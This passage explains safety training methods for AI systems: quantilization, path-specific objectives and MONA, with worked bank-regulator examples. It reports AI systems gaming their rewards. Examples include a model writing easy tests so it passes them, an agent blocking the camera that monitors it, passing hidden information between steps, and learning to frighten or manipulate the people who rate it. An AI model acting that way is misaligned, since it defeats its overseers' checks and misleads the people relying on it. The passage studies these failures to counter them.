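MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound applies to one choice, but a system that writes a text sentence by sentence makes many. If it picks each of ten sentences from the best hundredth of the ordinary continuations, the complete text can be 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would be in ordinary writing, so the bound gives no protection. Quantilizing over complete texts keeps the factor at 100, but the risks of separate texts still add up. If each explanation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 100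 times the ordinary risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand explanations is almost 10%, compared with 0.1% for ordinary ones.

A smaller q isn't always worth having, either. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into a score that the designer has written down and a hidden part. If ordinary behaviour has an average hidden loss of k, a quantilizer is guaranteed an average value of at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 2 and invented scores, the guarantee works out as follows:

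| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 200 | −110 |

Choosing from the best tenth is worthwhile here because some fairly common actions score much better than average. *When to use quantilization* argues that in many cases there are no such actions, and that plain imitation then offers the best guarantee.

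The guarantee also requires a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary explanations have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden loss of 100. The average hidden loss is zero, but if the harmful half gets the higher scores, a quantilizer chooses only from that half and loses 100 every time. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right assumption for fully general tasks, because an action's distant effects could be enormously good or bad. A short explanation of a bank forecast is a better candidate for quantilizing.

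Carey tested the method on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to drive up a hill to a finish line, but the score measured how far to the right it was, so an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the learner collected points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing and beat the score-maximising learner in all three games.

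The comparison with plain imitation was much less favourable, although the paper's summary claims success against the baselines. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation at making the robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One possible reason is a shortage of examples, since the best hundredth of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The guarantee applied only to pinball, and not strictly even there, because the quantilizers only approximated the ideal distribution.

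A quantilizer's choice depends on the score, the fraction q and the ordinary collection of outputs. The score and q are short enough to write on one page. Anyone can sample from the collection and read the results, but rare disasters are hard to find this way. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million is disastrous, auditors would have to read about three million outputs and find no disastrous ones.

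### Counting some effects and not others

A quantilizer weighs all the effects that its score covers. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead separate effects by how they come about. They label some parts of the world delicate, meaning a system shouldn't use them as a means to an end. Training then rewards the system only for effects that don't pass through those parts.

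Arbital describes a simple, related design, a planning oracle that gains nothing from persuading people to carry out its plans. A path-specific objective can likewise remove the gain from changing a reader's fear, trust or political opinions.

For example, a system might write to a regulator about a troubled bank. The bank's chance of survival is 0.5, plus 0.2 times the chance that the regulator understands the problem, plus 0.3 times the chance that the regulator is frightened into acting. Without any message, the chance of fright is 0.1. The designers label fright as delicate, so the objective uses 0.1 for this chance whatever the message says.

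| Message | Chance of understanding | Chance of fright | Survival, all effects | Survival, fright held at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Alarming | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

A system that counts all effects sends the alarming message, but one with the path-specific objective sends the plain message because frightening the regulator no longer raises its score.

However, the system has no more reason to avoid frightening the regulator than to cause fear. A third message that was equally alarming but slightly clearer than the plain one, with a 0.95 chance of understanding, would score 0.72 and be chosen. The method is therefore best suited to things that rarely change much unless somebody is trying to change them. Political opinions may be like that, but the mood of a regulator with a failing bank probably isn't.

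The objective also means designers don't have to specify how frightened a regulator ought to be, which would be very hard to put into a score. But they do have to know which effects pass through fear. Frightened people may read more carefully, or stop reading. If fear changes the regulator's understanding and the designers' causal diagram has no arrow from fear to understanding, the system can still benefit from causing fear through its effect on understanding. Arbital warns more generally that such designs fail when designers can't separate one aspect of agency from the rest.

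Here the choice is part of the training objective. Outsiders can inspect the causal diagram and argue about which arrows are missing. The quantity the system maximises is harder to check, because it depends on a hypothetical regulator who read the alarming message without being alarmed. Nobody can observe that person, so developers have to simulate them.

### Rewarding a judge's foresight

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training looks. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose it in a paper of the same name as a remedy for tricks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so it reinforces any early step that makes a later reward easier to get. MONA replaces the later rewards with a judge's opinion:

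- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + rewards from later steps;
- MONA: reward for this step + the judge's approval of this step.

The judge may look as far ahead as they like. They approve a step if they expect it to be useful later, but they decide before anyone sees what it leads to.

Suppose a system first advises a regulator on which records to collect, and is later rewarded for forecasting from them. Full records would earn it 0.6, and records chosen to make the forecast easy would earn it 0.9, so ordinary training favours asking for the easy records. MONA doesn't use that later reward to train the first step, and relies on a judge's rating of the advice instead. If the judge gives 0.8 to the request for full records and 0.3 to the request for easy ones, training favours full records. The judge can give the low rating simply because they see no good reason for the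 odd request, without detecting a scheme to make the forecast easier.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, each of which allowed a trick that takes more than one step. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. The second concerned loan applications, where a model could pass hidden information from one step to the next. In the third, a simple simulated world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could get more reward by blocking the camera that monitored it. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the trick in all three settings, and MONA avoided it. The results support the mechanism, but they don't show how MONA would do on a project lasting weeks, because the designers had built in the tricks and two of the settings had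 only two steps.

MONA doesn't stop a trick that works in a single step. The bank forecaster that announces 1.0 gets its reward from that one forecast, so MONA would discourage the exaggeration only if the judge disapproved of it. The judge also reads the answers, so MONA could still teach a system to manipulate whoever gives the ratings, as training on simulated users' feedback did.

Relying on the judge's approval also limits the system's ability. The judge won't approve a good step if it can't see the step's value, so the system will tend to learn only strategies that make sense to the judge. This may be acceptable for a system that answers questions, since an explanation is of doubtful use anyway if no expert can recognise its merits.

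Developers will be tempted to improve the judge, for example by training an automatic judge to approve the kinds of step that led to high rewards last month. The judge's approval would then be an estimate of later rewards, and the system would again learn to favour the easy records. The same would happen if a developer trained twenty systems with MONA and kept the one whose forecasts scored best over the following year.

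In MONA, the choice over consequences comes from the judge's ratings. If people rate the steps and write down their reasons, an auditor can check whether each step deserved its rating. If the judge is automatic, the auditor has to examine a second neural network and find out what its developers trained it on.
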